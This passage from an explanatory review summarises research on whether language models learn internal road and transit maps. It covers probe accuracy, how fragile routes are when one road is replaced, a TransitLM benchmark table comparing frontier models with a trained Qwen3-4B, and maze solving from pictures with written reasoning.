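The layout helped the model head the right way, but the model never produced an exact route for places it had not seen in any route. This may be partly because the layout was imprecise. Even in a model trained on trips to and from every place, the probe's average error had grown to 3.5 km, too much to identify the right road when roads are 1 km apart.

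The model also learned a rough layout from routes alone. Without the first stage, a probe could locate the named places to within 11 km and the traveller's current position to within 5 km. But the instructions include the distance and direction of every stretch, which is far more information than the taxi models received.

The routes were fragile in much the same way as those from the taxi models trained on shortest paths. When the researchers replaced one road in one of the model's correct routes, it chose a correct next road only 11.9% of the time. It recovered more often at turning points that were common in training. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of the road network is fragmented, but they did not test whether it had lost track of its position instead. The training also destroyed the model's general language ability, so the result applies to a specialised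 model that began as a general one.

### Planning on real maps in 2026

*TransitLM* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could plan public transport trips in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu without a map or any tools. The table compares three leading models from early 2026 with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 12.9 million records from the navigation service Amap. A route is connected if every pair of consecutive stations shares a line or has a valid transfer. An exact match uses the same lines and stations as the route the traveller chose, and the exact-match figures are shares of the connected routes.

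| Model | Connected | Exact match | Exact match from coordinates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.5% | 18.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 40.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the records | 97.0% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

Whether a route is connected is a better test of a map than whether it is exact, since an inexact route may still be good, but a connected route can be in the wrong part of the city. When the prompt gave only coordinates, without place names, the share of DeepSeek-V4's routes that were connected rose from 65% to 80%, but the share of those routes that began and ended within reach of the traveller's endpoints fell from 72% to 17%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models fall back on well-known stations they have memorised.

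The trained model's success is ambiguous evidence that it learned a map from journeys, because its data also included a million descriptions of stations and lines, with the order of stops. When the researchers kept the descriptions but cut the journey records to one-sixteenth, 94.0% of routes were still connected, but exact matches fell to 49.9%. The descriptions may therefore account for much of the connectivity, and the journeys for the finer choice of route. Guo and colleagues all work for Amap's owner, Alibaba, and its routing engine generated the recorded routes. When they gave general-purpose models candidate routes from that engine, exact matches rose to about 72%, so a model with tools has little need for its own map of the network.

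A model can also write a map down before planning. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and no tools. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 with medium-length reasoning. Without reasoning it solved 15, eight of which were nearly empty mazes with straight paths. The written reasoning typically turned the picture into a text grid and then tried paths step by step. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly had trouble reading the picture, since its success rate rose from 31% to 90% when the prompt supplied the correct grid. Rodríguez Salgado argues that high scores reached this way don't show human-like spatial planning, but they do show that a model can use an explicit map it has written itself, at least while the maze is small. On 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 ran into its token limit and solved only four of ten.
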